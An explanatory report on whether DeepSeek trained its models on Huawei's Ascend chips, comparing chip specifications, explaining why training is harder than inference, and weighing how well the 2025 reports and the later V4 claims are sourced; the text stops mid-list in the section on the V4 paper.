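# Huawei, DeepSeek and the reported difficulty of training on Ascend chips

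## What are Ascend chips, and why is training harder for them than inference?

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company that publishes its language models for anyone to download and run. It became widely known in January 2025 with R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Huawei, based in Shenzhen, makes telecoms equipment and smartphones and designs Ascend, China's leading family of AI chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train R1's successor on Ascend chips, then gone back to chips from the US company Nvidia. According to the report, DeepSeek kept Ascend for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests.

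Besides supplying chips, Huawei hosts DeepSeek's models through its cloud business, Huawei Cloud, which also rents out Ascend computing. In his September keynote, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), Eric Xu said that Huawei Cloud had worked around the clock to support DeepSeek's growing traffic. Hosting a model means running inference, so we can learn little from it about whether anyone can train a large model on the same chips.

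### The Ascend line

Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 in 2019. It followed with the 910B in 2022 and, in 2024, the 910C, which joins two large pieces of silicon in one package. The 910B and 910C were the Ascend chips on the market when DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a model on Ascend hardware.

The 2026 generation, the 950, comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. Huawei built the 950PR for prefill, the stage of inference in which the model reads the user's prompt. It built the 950DT for training and for decode, the stage in which the model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. According to Xu, the 950DT handles both jobs because both need a lot of bandwidth, to memory and between chips. The 950DT was planned for the last quarter of 2026, later than the 950PR.

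The table lists published peak figures. The figures for the 910 series and Nvidia come from *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), and most of those for the 950 come from Xu.

| Chip | Year | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Bandwidth to other chips (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 2022 | 376 (16-bit) | 1.6 | 0.39 |
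| Ascend 910C | 2024 | 752 (16-bit) | 3.2 | 0.54 to 0.8 |
| Ascend 950PR | 2026 | 1,000 (8-bit) | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Ascend 950DT | 2026 | 1,000 (8-bit) | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 989 (16-bit) | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 2,250 (16-bit) | 8.0 | 1.8 |

(The range for the 910C reflects a disagreement. Blablová and Rahman list 0.54, while Xu's claim that the 950 has 2.5 times the 910C's bandwidth implies about 0.8.)

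In July 2025, a month before the Financial Times story, Blablová and Rahman put the gap between the 910C and the B200, then Nvidia's leading chip, at three to one. The 910C has 76% of the older H100's theoretical peak speed, but in DeepSeek's own testing it reached about 60% of the H100's performance.

Newer figures look worse for Huawei. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the 950 has roughly half the arithmetic speed of an H100, and that Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950. Part of the wider gap comes from number formats, because the 2025 comparison used 16-bit arithmetic and the later one used 4-bit, which suits inference better than training. But the 950 is also a step down from the 910C on the measure used in US export rules, which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 scores about 15,800, the 910C about 12,000 and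 the 950 only 8,000.

Epoch AI attributes this to manufacturing. TSMC in Taiwan reportedly made many of the 910C's processor dies, whereas the 950 depends much more on the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. Large dies are more likely to contain a defect, so Huawei probably made the 950's dies smaller to get more working chips. Tom's Hardware rates the 950PR more favorably, placing it between Nvidia's H100 and H200. That ranking probably compares the 950's 4-bit speed with the 8-bit speed of the older Nvidia chips, which have no native 4-bit mode.

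Huawei tries to make up the difference by using more chips. Its supernodes connect many Ascend chips over a fast network so that they work as one machine. The 910C version has 384 chips, against 72 in Nvidia's comparable rack. Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of the 910C supernodes by September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026), and supernodes built with the Ascend 950 had entered commercial use. The largest 950DT version is designed for 8,192 chips. Epoch AI thinks these systems are arguably where Huawei competes best. They also use a lot of power, and Tom's Hardware reports that the 384-chip system draws nearly four times as much as Nvidia's equivalent.

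### What a training run does

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, sets them by repeating one cycle many thousands of times:

1. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the model, which predicts each next token. The gap between the predictions and the real text gives an error score.
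2. In the backward pass, the chips work back through the model from that score and calculate, for every parameter, which way and how strongly a small change would move the error. These values are the gradients.
3. Different groups of chips have processed different pieces of text, so they exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every group applies the same update to its copy of the parameters, and the next cycle starts from there.
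5. Every so often the system saves a checkpoint, a full copy of its state, to storage.

Inference consists of the first step alone, without the error score. It has no gradients to exchange and the parameters never change.

Training takes roughly three times as much computation per token as inference because it adds a backward pass. For a model with N parameters, the forward pass takes about 2N operations per token (one multiplication and one addition for each parameter), and the backward pass takes about 4N. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many sub-networks, N counts only the parameters used to process that token.

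Training and inference differ even more in how much memory they need. A common training method stores 16 bytes per parameter: two for the parameter, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the parameter, and eight for two running averages used to calculate the update. A model with 671 billion parameters, the size of R1, would therefore need nearly 11 terabytes, enough to fill 84 Ascend 910Cs of 128 gigabytes each before processing any text. For inference, at one byte per parameter, the same model fits on six.

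### Why the chips must keep in step

Memory determines only the minimum number of chips needed for training. Developers use far more so that they can process trillions of tokens in weeks rather than years. Frontier training uses tens of thousands of chips, according to Epoch AI. All of them work on the same training step, and none can begin the next until the gradients from the current one have arrived.

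Small fault rates therefore add up. Suppose a chip and its share of the cabling fail once every 50,000 hours, or a little under six years. A cluster of 2,000 such chips would have a failure about once a day, and a cluster of 20,000 would have one every two and a half hours. Unless the software can work around the fault, the whole run stops until engineers replace or isolate the part. The run then resumes from the last checkpoint, and any progress since then is lost, so fault detection, spare capacity and fast checkpoints matter about as much as the chip itself.

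The damage from a slow link is harder to see. If one connection runs at half speed, thousands of healthy chips sit idle in every cycle until its data arrives. Mixture-of-experts models are especially vulnerable because their chips must also send tokens to one another during each pass. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) calculate from DeepSeek's published figures that a simple implementation of a mixture-of-experts layer would spend close to half its time on this traffic.

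Numerical errors may be the worst of the three because they can occur without causing a crash. Shan and colleagues found a case in Nvidia's own inference software. One routine assumed an internal width of 4,096 numbers, but the larger version of V4, the model DeepSeek released in April 2026, uses 7,168. After Nvidia's engineers removed the check that had caught the mismatch, the software produced corrupted output without reporting an error, and nobody noticed for about a week. Engineers can correct an inference error by fixing the routine and running the query again, but in training each bad update becomes the starting point for the next, so a week of silent corruption could waste a week of computing on the entire cluster.

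Inference gives an operator much more flexibility than training. Shan and colleagues examined a trace of the smaller V4 model on the Ascend 950DT in which 16 processes shared the work. An operator can run hundreds of such groups independently, and if one fails, its users' requests go to another. The groups can be in different buildings and even use different makes of chip. This suits China, whose supply of domestic chips Blablová and Rahman describe as scattered across many developers.

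Post-training, the further training of a pre-trained model, can combine training and inference. When it uses reinforcement learning, the model generates large numbers of trial answers, which is inference, and then learns from them.

### CUDA and CANN

Nvidia's clusters also have faults, slow links and numerical errors, but Nvidia has a long head start in the software that deals with them.

Programmers use Nvidia's chips through a software layer called CUDA, and Huawei's counterpart for Ascend is CANN. Both supply kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Most AI developers write in a general framework such as PyTorch, which calls the kernels for them, so in principle a model can move from one chip to another with few changes. But the model's speed depends on how well each kernel fits the hardware: how much data it loads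 at once, where it keeps intermediate results, and which calculations it overlaps with communication.

Ascend differs from Nvidia's chips on these points. It has separate cores for matrix arithmetic and for simpler element-by-element work, each running its own code, and a good kernel has to keep both busy. The 910 generation applies each instruction to a long block of numbers and reads memory in pieces of 512 bytes. Nvidia's chips run many small threads, which handle scattered data better. With the 950, Huawei added a thread-based mode and cut the size of each read to 128 bytes. These changes should make Nvidia code easier to port, though they probably also mean that kernels tuned for the 910C need reworking.

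The experience of AMD, Nvidia's main US rival, shows how much kernels matter. When V4 came out, it barely ran on AMD's MI355X chip. Shan and colleagues measured a more than hundredfold improvement on the same chip within 26 days, nearly all of it from replacing generic fallback code with kernels written for the hardware.

Porting a model to Ascend for inference is only part of the work needed to train it there. For training, each operation in the forward pass also needs a matching kernel for the backward pass, and the exchange of gradients needs its own tuned code.

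CANN appeared in 2019, twelve years after CUDA. In 2025 Blablová and Rahman reported that developers often called it bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented, and that Huawei was sending engineers to large customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help move their training code across. Many Chinese teams had settled on Ascend for inference and kept their limited Nvidia chips for large training runs, the same arrangement the Financial Times reported at DeepSeek. Huawei has since opened much of CANN's code to outside developers. According to Shan and colleagues, CANN and CUDA were the only software stacks that ran V4 properly on the day of its release. That is a big improvement since 2025, though it applies to inference rather than training.

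### Why DeepSeek would try Ascend at all

Given all this, Chinese developers would have little reason to train on anything but Nvidia's chips if US export controls didn't limit their access. In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100. Nvidia responded with weaker versions for the Chinese market, including the H20. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 too, which froze orders, and in July Nvidia announced that the licences would be granted.

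Beijing, meanwhile, urged Chinese companies to adopt domestic chips and later refused imports of the H20. McGuire, who argues for keeping the US controls in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, interprets that refusal as a negotiating tactic. This is plausible, but it is a guess about motives. Tom's Hardware describes a push to meet up to 80% of demand from domestic sources. Washington relented somewhat in December 2025, announcing that it would allow sales of the stronger H200. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips were still not directly available in China in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

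Using Ascend chips also carried risks. Blablová and Rahman point out that US rules effectively blacklist the use of Chinese AI chips anywhere in the world, so a company that adopts them could face American sanctions. But the H20, the only other chip DeepSeek could hope to buy openly for a large training run in mid-2025, was much slower on paper. McGuire credits the H200 with more than six times the processing power of the H20. The H200 is close to the H100 in arithmetic speed, so the H20 has less than a quarter of the 910C's peak speed.

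## What did the 2025 reports say, and how well are they sourced?

The claim that DeepSeek tried and failed to train a model on Ascend comes from one article, the Financial Times' *DeepSeek’s next AI model delayed by attempt to use Chinese chips* (2025), published on 14 August. The press called the model R2. The table lists the article's main claims and the people it attributes them to. The table draws mostly on insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025), which quotes parts of the article, and on Tom's Hardware's fuller summary, *DeepSeek reportedly urged by Chinese authorities to train new model on Huawei*.

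| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| After R1, Chinese officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend instead of Nvidia chips | Three unnamed people |
| DeepSeek had "persistent technical issues" while training R2 on Ascend | Unnamed sources, apparently the same three |
| Huawei sent engineers to help on site, but DeepSeek never managed a successful training run | Unnamed sources |
| DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference | Unnamed sources, apparently the same three |
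| The failure was a main reason R2 missed its planned May launch | One unnamed person familiar with the project |
| Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's in stability, connection speed and software | Unnamed industry sources |
| Huawei has "growing pains" that it will overcome | Ritwik Gupta, University of California, Berkeley |

Three sources are reasonable support for a newspaper story about a secretive company. But readers can't tell whether these people worked at DeepSeek, at Huawei or in government, or whether they saw the failed runs themselves. The claim about the launch is weaker because it depends on one person. Reuters had reported the May date earlier in the year, but according to Gizmochina's *DeepSeek has no plans to launch its R2 model in August* (2025), DeepSeek had never confirmed a date.

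Gupta, an AI researcher, is the only named person in the table and commented as an outside expert. In SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek R2 model release reportedly held back by faulty Huawei chips* (2025), he argues that the lack of leading models trained on Huawei hardware today "doesn't mean it won't happen in the future". His forecast about Huawei adds no evidence about what went wrong at DeepSeek.

Tom's Hardware treats the comparison with Nvidia as an explanation of the failed run, listing stability, connection speed and software as the problems DeepSeek ran into. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* instead attributes the comparison to industry sources talking about Chinese chips in general. The Decoder's reading seems more likely, because the words insideHPC quotes compare Huawei's products with Nvidia's and don't mention R2. If so, the only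 description of the failure itself is "persistent technical issues".

DeepSeek was also still working with Huawei to make R2 compatible with Ascend chips for inference, according to TrendForce's *DeepSeek R2 Model Launch Reportedly Delayed Amid Huawei Ascend Chip Hurdles*.

### What nobody disclosed

No outlet with its own sources gave the model of Ascend chip, the number used, the stage of training or the type of failure. Without these details, we can't say how badly the episode reflects on Huawei.

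The chip was probably the 910C, Huawei's best at the time, but it could have been the 910B. The scale also matters because a failure on a few hundred chips would be much more damaging than one on 10,000, where even Nvidia's customers face frequent faults.

The stage of training at which the failure occurred is just as uncertain. DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3, which it had already pre-trained. If it planned to make R2 the same way, the failure may have come in post-training, which usually needs far less computing. If R2 was an entirely new model, DeepSeek would have had to pre-train it first. Tom's Hardware noted in August that nobody outside the company knew whether DeepSeek had finished pre-training R2.

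The phrase "successful training run" is vague. A run could fail by crashing repeatedly, going too slowly to be worth finishing, or producing a bad model, and each failure would point to a different weakness.

### How the story changed in retelling

Many outlets repeated the Financial Times story without adding sources of their own, and some changed it. *DeepSeek's launch of new AI model delayed by Huawei chip issues*, by Mishra for Reuters, is a single paragraph that credits the Financial Times and has no sources of its own. SiliconANGLE nevertheless wrote that three anonymous sources had spoken to Reuters, which makes it look as though two news organizations had confirmed the story separately.

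SiliconANGLE also placed the official advice after the US ban on the H20 in April 2025, while other outlets placed it after R1's release in January. The earlier date fits the rest of the story better, because an attempt that began after the ban would have started only weeks before the planned May launch.

The reports also differ on the replacement chip. insideHPC, Tom's Hardware and The Decoder say only that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The Register, quoted in Slashdot's *Dodgy Huawei Chips Nearly Sunk DeepSeek's Next-Gen R2 Model*, says DeepSeek started again on H20s. TweakTown's *Huawei pressure blamed for DeepSeek's next-gen AI model delay* also names the H20, and says the failed chip was the 910C. TechRadar's *Chaos at DeepSeek as R2 launch crashes into hardware problems* describes the H20 as the chip that officials wanted DeepSeek to stop relying on.

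This detail matters because the H20 has less than a quarter of the 910C's peak speed. If DeepSeek gave up on the 910C for the H20, that would be strong evidence that peak speed counts for little when the software and connections don't work well. But the sources may well have meant Nvidia's faster H100s and H800s. Tom's Hardware lists a reported DeepSeek fleet of 50,000 Nvidia chips, of which 30,000 were H20s and the rest were H100s and H800s.

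Other changes made the failure sound worse:

- "Technical issues", which could include software bugs, became "hardware failures" at Tom's Hardware and "faulty" chips in SiliconANGLE's headline.
- TweakTown dropped the word "successful" and wrote that R2 couldn't complete a single training run.
- Officials who had "encouraged" DeepSeek were putting "pressure" on it in The Register's version. This may be fair, since The Information, a US technology news site, later used the same word for the government's treatment of Chinese tech companies generally.

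### The Information's report of June 2025

The Information had published its own account of R2 on 26 June, seven weeks before the Financial Times. *DeepSeek's R2 AI Model Could Create Too Much Demand for Nvidia Chips* (Sophia, 2025), a summary for Reuters, separates two claims that later coverage often merged. Two people with knowledge of the situation said DeepSeek hadn't set a release date because its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was unhappy with R2's performance. Employees of Chinese cloud companies said a shortage of Nvidia chips could slow R2's adoption after its release.

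The shortage in this report was therefore of chips for inference. Most cloud customers ran R1 on H20s, and a surge in demand for R2 would have overwhelmed the cloud companies' supply. The Information's own synopsis likewise says the shortage would limit how quickly and widely customers in China adopted R2.

Several outlets misread this as a shortage of chips for training. TechNode reported that the export restrictions had delayed R2's development. Techzine went further in *DeepSeek delayed by GPU export restrictions*, claiming that customers' use of H20s had left DeepSeek with no capacity to train the model. Tom's Hardware blamed the shortage for holding up development in its headline, *AI disruptor DeepSeek's next-gen model delayed by Nvidia GPU export restrictions*, but the article's details are mostly about running the model for customers. In August, Tom's Hardware cited "a previous report"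 that the shortage had affected R2's schedule. It probably meant this article. If so, it used a misreading from June as evidence for a second cause of the delay.

### Training smaller models on Huawei chips

On 29 August, two weeks after the Financial Times story, The Information reported that DeepSeek had decided to use Huawei's chips to train some of its smaller models, citing three people with knowledge of the effort. According to the report, DeepSeek would keep using Nvidia's chips for its largest and most powerful models.

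The facts in the two August reports are compatible, though the reports give opposite impressions. The Financial Times presented the R2 episode as a sign of dependence on Nvidia, while The Information called the new decision a turning point in Chinese companies' use of US technology. R2 was meant to be DeepSeek's flagship, so under that division it would be trained on Nvidia chips. A smaller model needs fewer chips, so there are fewer faults and less data to exchange between chips. A company that had failed to train a large model on Ascend might sensibly try a small one next.

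The reports would conflict only if DeepSeek had failed to train any model on Ascend, including small test models. Some summaries of the Financial Times article are vague enough to be read that way, although the trouble they describe is with R2. Even on that reading, The Information reported only that DeepSeek had decided to use the chips, not that it had finished training a model on them. The Information also didn't specify how small the models were.

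Later reporting fits the same division. In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips to develop its next major model. In September 2026, Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* said DeepSeek had tried Huawei hardware for training but continued to rely on Nvidia. That statement may repeat the 2025 story, so it shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

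The account from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis is closer to independent. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (September 2025) wrote that the use of Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that the firm had already reported this in July. The July article, *DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025), came out six weeks before the Financial Times story, so it can't have copied it. However, the September article gives no source for the claim, and the July one introduces the subject as "rumors of a delayed R2". SemiAnalysis and the Financial Times may have heard the same rumors from the same people.

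### Why was R2 late?

Trouble with Ascend is only one of the reported explanations. The best-supported alternative is that Liang was dissatisfied with the model, which The Information attributed to two sources. This is compatible with the Financial Times's account, since failed training runs could have left DeepSeek with less time and computing power to improve R2. But if Liang was judging R2's performance by June, after engineers had spent several months refining it, some version of R2 must already have existed. If no Ascend run had succeeded, DeepSeek presumably trained that version on Nvidia chips. So it had either gone back to Nvidia well before August or been working on both kinds of chip at once.

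Labeling the training data may also have been a problem. TechRadar and The Register both mention this, and TechRadar says the labeling took longer than expected. Both were retelling the Financial Times story, so the detail probably came from there, though most other summaries leave it out.

The Chinese outlet Mydrivers, in a report summarized by TrendForce, offered a different explanation involving data. Its unnamed industry sources said that R1 had relied on data from OpenAI, that R2 needed much more data, and that the data available in China was of fairly low quality. They also said a severe shortage of high-end chips was slowing training. Patel and colleagues similarly suggest that R2 and V4 would already have been out if export controls hadn't held back Ascend production. That is an estimate of what might have happened, from a firm that wants tighter controls.

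These causes could all have contributed. DeepSeek probably tried Ascend for R2 and went back to Nvidia, but it is much less certain that this was the main reason for the delay.

### V3.1 and the UE8M0 format

A week after the Financial Times story, DeepSeek released V3.1, an update to V3. Jiang reports in *DeepSeek’s ‘UE8M0 FP8’ innovation seen as boost for China’s AI self-sufficiency* that DeepSeek said it had trained the model with a format called UE8M0 FP8, which suited Chinese chips due out soon. DeepSeek didn't name the chipmaker.

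FP8 stores each number in eight bits, half the space of the common 16-bit formats, but its range is narrow. In E4M3, the version DeepSeek had used before, the largest value is 448. Developers therefore divide a block of numbers by a shared scale factor before storing them, then multiply by it again during the calculation.

UE8M0 is a format for the scale factor. It has eight bits for an exponent and none for a sign or a fraction, so the scale can only be a power of two. If the largest number in a block is 3,000, dividing by 4 gives 750, which is still too large, so the scale has to be 8, which gives 375. A scale of 6.7 would use more of the available range, but a chip can multiply by a power of two just by adding to the exponent, which takes simpler circuitry.

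Some coverage overstated the change. The Decoder described UE8M0 as a move away from E4M3, but the two do different jobs and a model can use both. Geopolitechs' *A Single Sentence From DeepSeek Sends Chinese Chip Stocks Soaring* credits UE8M0 with a 75% cut in memory traffic. That is the saving from replacing 32-bit numbers with 8-bit ones, but most developers already used 16 bits or fewer. The format is also not specific to China, since Nvidia's Blackwell chips support it.

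Huawei could plausibly have been the unnamed chipmaker. Cunningham (2026) points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* that the 910C has no native FP8 support, whereas the 950 series does. Huawei presented its plans for the 950 a month after V3.1 came out. Investors, however, favored Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer. Its shares rose 20% in one day, the most the exchange allows, and another 11% the next, according to Interconnected's *The real DeepSeek moment just arrived*.

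DeepSeek probably didn't train V3.1 on chips that weren't yet on sale, so the format is weak evidence about whether Ascend could have trained R2. But it suggests that DeepSeek was still preparing its models for Chinese hardware after the reported failure.

### Did R2 ever come out?

DeepSeek has not released a model called R2. Its next major model was V4, which it released as a preview on 24 April 2026 (Muller 2026, *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model*). By October, SemiAnalysis was analyzing V4.1 Flash.

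DeepSeek may have had no further use for the name R2. R1 was a separate reasoning model, whereas V3.1 combined quick answers and step-by-step reasoning in one system, according to Goldman's *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5* (2025). It is unknown whether any work on R2 went into V3.1 or V4.

Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei appears to have publicly confirmed or denied the failed training. DeepSeek didn't immediately respond when Reuters asked about R2 in June 2025. In August it reportedly denied that R2 would come out that month, but the denial wasn't about the Ascend chips. KrASIA's *DeepSeek says no R2 model yet* (2025) attributed the denial to the company, while Gizmochina attributed it to a source close to DeepSeek.

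In July 2026 a transcript of Liang speaking to investors circulated online. Chinese media reported that he had talked about relying on Nvidia chips for AI development. Bloomberg said in its Fortune report (2026) that it had not verified the transcript, and DeepSeek didn't immediately respond to questions about it.

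## How has the cooperation developed since, and what was V4 trained on?

Since the failed R2 run, DeepSeek and Huawei have worked together mainly on inference, and by December 2026 DeepSeek was serving substantial user traffic from Ascend chips. When DeepSeek released V4, it didn't disclose which chips it had used to train the model, so that is much harder to establish.

### Early access and the V4 launch

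AI developers normally show a major model to Nvidia and AMD before release so that the chipmakers can tune their software for it. DeepSeek withheld V4 from both companies and gave Chinese chipmakers, including Huawei, a head start of several weeks, according to two people cited in Reuters' *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia, sources say* (2026). Nvidia and AMD declined to comment, and Reuters couldn't establish DeepSeek's reason. Ben Bajarin of the research firm Creative Strategies thought the decision was probably part of a Chinese government effort to disadvantage US hardware in China.

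If so, it didn't achieve much. Shan and colleagues found that the two main open-source programs for serving language models, vLLM and SGLang, ran V4 on Nvidia chips on its release day. Huawei benefited more. Only Nvidia's software could run R1 properly on the day DeepSeek released it in January 2025, but DeepSeek served part of its own V4 traffic on Huawei chips from the start.

DeepSeek released the V4 preview in two sizes on 24 April 2026. According to its technical paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. A few hours after the release, Huawei engineers explained in a livestream how they had adapted the 950PR, the 950DT and the CANN software to V4. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that Huawei said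 it had adapted its whole supernode line for V4 inference.

But Huawei couldn't yet supply enough of the new chips. DeepSeek said in a footnote to its announcement, translated in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026), that a shortage of high-end computing capacity limited its V4-Pro service. It expected to cut Pro's price significantly once Huawei shipped Ascend 950 supernodes in volume in the second half of the year. In the meantime, Pro cost up to 12 times as much as Flash.

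### Ascend versions of DeepSeek's kernels

On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend support for six of the software projects it relies on. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) lists them as TileLang, DeepGEMM, DeepEP, TileKernels, FlashMLA and DeepSelect. DeepGEMM multiplies matrices, DeepEP moves tokens between the experts of a mixture-of-experts model, and FlashMLA handles attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones.

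TileLang, a language for writing kernels, is probably the most important of the six. The programmer describes a calculation in fairly general terms, and a compiler turns it into code for a particular chip. A developer who changes chips therefore has less to rewrite than with CUDA, though the code still needs tuning. DeepSeek writes in the V4 paper that its TileLang kernels replaced most of the hundreds of small standard operations the model would otherwise have needed, and that it relies on them for large-scale training as well as inference.

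The September release therefore covers some of what DeepSeek would need to train on Ascend chips, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek had trained a model on those chips.

### DeepInfer

On 1 December DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash to customers. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), DeepSeek also gave figures from two hours of operation on the Ascend 950. Requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, the median wait for the first output token was 277 milliseconds, and each stream then produced about 138 tokens per second.

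Most of the input came from a cache. When a request begins with text the system has already processed, such as the earlier part of a long conversation, the system can load the stored results instead of calculating them again, which greatly shortens the wait. If V4.1 Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token, as V4-Flash does, processing 98,000 new tokens would take about 2,500 trillion operations. One Ascend 950 would need two and a half seconds at its peak speed, though DeepSeek could split the work among several chips. The 277 milliseconds therefore mostly reflect good caching. The output speed is better evidence about the chips, since the system can't take new output from a cache.

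In *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, Chu (2026) adds that each chip brought in 118 yuan (about $17.60) an hour at off-peak prices. This is revenue, not profit, and it depends on what DeepSeek charges. Neither article gives the number of chips or simultaneous users, so we can't tell how much of DeepSeek's traffic runs on Ascend.

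DeepInfer is software for inference, not training, although Chu also quotes a commentator who presents the deployment as an example of "training Chinese models on Chinese chips". The machines in the snapshot did use the 950DT, the chip DeepSeek would most likely use for training, so DeepSeek now has experience of running it under real traffic.

### What each company gains

Shan and Patel argue that each company has what the other lacks. Huawei has chips and its own Pangu models, but no leading AI lab to prove that the chips can train and run frontier models. DeepSeek has the models and the engineers, but can't buy all the computing power it needs. DeepSeek's kernels make Ascend more useful, and in return DeepSeek gets a supply of chips that US export controls can't cut off as easily.

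Within about a week of V4's release, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had approached Huawei about new orders for the Ascend 950, according to three people cited in a Reuters story that Capacity summarized.

DeepSeek's gain is less certain, because those companies are now competing with it for the same chips. Shan and Patel report that only a fraction of the 950's processor dies and memory stacks meet Huawei's target specification, so Huawei sorts them into many grades. ChinaTalk argues that the work on Chinese chips has already taken money and staff from DeepSeek, and probably led to a failed training run that delayed V4 by months.

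Shan and Patel nevertheless expect DeepSeek to mainly use Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. They don't forecast training and inference separately, and inference could move to Huawei first.

### Conflicting accounts of V4's training

In December 2025, four months before V4's release, The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). A US official made a similar claim in February 2026 in Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). On V4's launch day, Baptista (2026) in Reuters and Gordon (2026) in Fortune's *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* both reported that Huawei had a role in training.

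| Date | Claim | Who made it | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwell chips | Unnamed sources, to The Information | An account of the smuggling route |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia | A senior US official, to Reuters | None |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek planned to say it had used Huawei's chips | A US official, to Reuters | None |
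| April 2026 | Huawei's chips did part of V4-Flash's training | Huawei, as reported by Baptista | None |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek said it trained V4 on Ascend | Gordon | No quotation or document |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek still trained V4 on Nvidia chips | ChinaTalk | A Chinese blogger's reading of the V4 paper |

According to The Information's sources, data centers in countries where Nvidia could legally sell Blackwell chips installed them and passed an inspection by the server makers. Smugglers then allegedly took the servers apart and shipped the chips to China.

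Two months later, Reuters presented the official's statement as US government confirmation that DeepSeek had used the chips. The official wouldn't say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained them, so outsiders can't judge whether the statement rested on separate evidence. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek didn't respond. The allegation came during a dispute in Washington over H200 sales to China, which gave officials a reason to publicize it, whether or not it was true.

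The prediction that DeepSeek would credit Huawei is hard to test because the official also expected DeepSeek to hide its use of American chips. Supporters of the allegation could therefore treat both silence about Nvidia and praise for Huawei as evidence for it. The eventual claim about training came from Huawei and covered only part of the work on the smaller model.

Baptista reports that Huawei's claim about training covered only V4-Flash. Another Reuters story, published by Emirates 24/7 as *DeepSeek's new AI model V4 adapted to run on Huawei chips*, refers only to "some of the V4's training process", which readers could easily take to include V4-Pro.

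Even interpreted generously, Huawei's claim covers a small share of the computing. DeepSeek pre-trained Flash on 32 trillion tokens and Pro on 33 trillion. At six operations per active parameter per token, that is about 2.5 trillion trillion operations for Flash and 9.7 trillion trillion for Pro. Flash therefore accounts for about a fifth of the total, and Huawei claimed only part of Flash's training.

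That part may have been post-training, or only the inference that post-training involves, rather than pre-training. The claim is still plausible, because it fits The Information's August 2025 report about training smaller models on Ascend.

Gordon writes in Fortune that DeepSeek "said it used" Ascend processors to train V4. This is probably a mistake. On the same day, Baptista attributed the claim about Ascend to Huawei and reported that DeepSeek hadn't said whether it trained V4 on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's own remark about the Ascend 950 was about the supply of chips for serving V4-Pro. Gordon may have combined the two companies' statements.

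### What the V4 paper shows

DeepSeek named its training chips in the V3 paper but not in the V4 paper, as McGuire points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). The V4 paper's sections on the training framework and pre-training are detailed enough to give learning rates and batch sizes, but they don't name the chips.

Ascend does appear in the section on expert parallelism, which means spreading a model's experts over many chips. DeepSeek divides the experts into small groups called waves. While the chips do the calculations for one wave, they also receive the tokens for the next and send back the results of the previous one. DeepSeek tested this method on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. Compared with strong baselines that keep communication and calculation separate, it ran 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast on general inference,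 and up to 1.96 times as fast on work where delays matter most, such as generating trial answers for reinforcement learning. The paper doesn't give separate results for the two makes of chip, and the version that DeepSeek published with it was for CUDA.

DeepSeek also calculates how fast the connections must be for this method to hide all the communication. For V4-Pro, they are fast enough if a chip performs at most 6,144 operations in the time it takes to send one byte. The Ascend 950 performs about 500 at its peak speed, by Huawei's figures, so its links within a supernode should be more than fast enough. But the calculation covers only the traffic between experts in the forward pass. Training sends more data than that, often over slower links between supernodes.

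None of this shows that DeepSeek trained V4 on Ascend, and other details suggest that it mostly used Nvidia:

- In describing the backward pass, DeepSeek explains how it adds up gradients across "SMs". These are streaming multiprocessors, Nvidia's name for the processing units in its chips.
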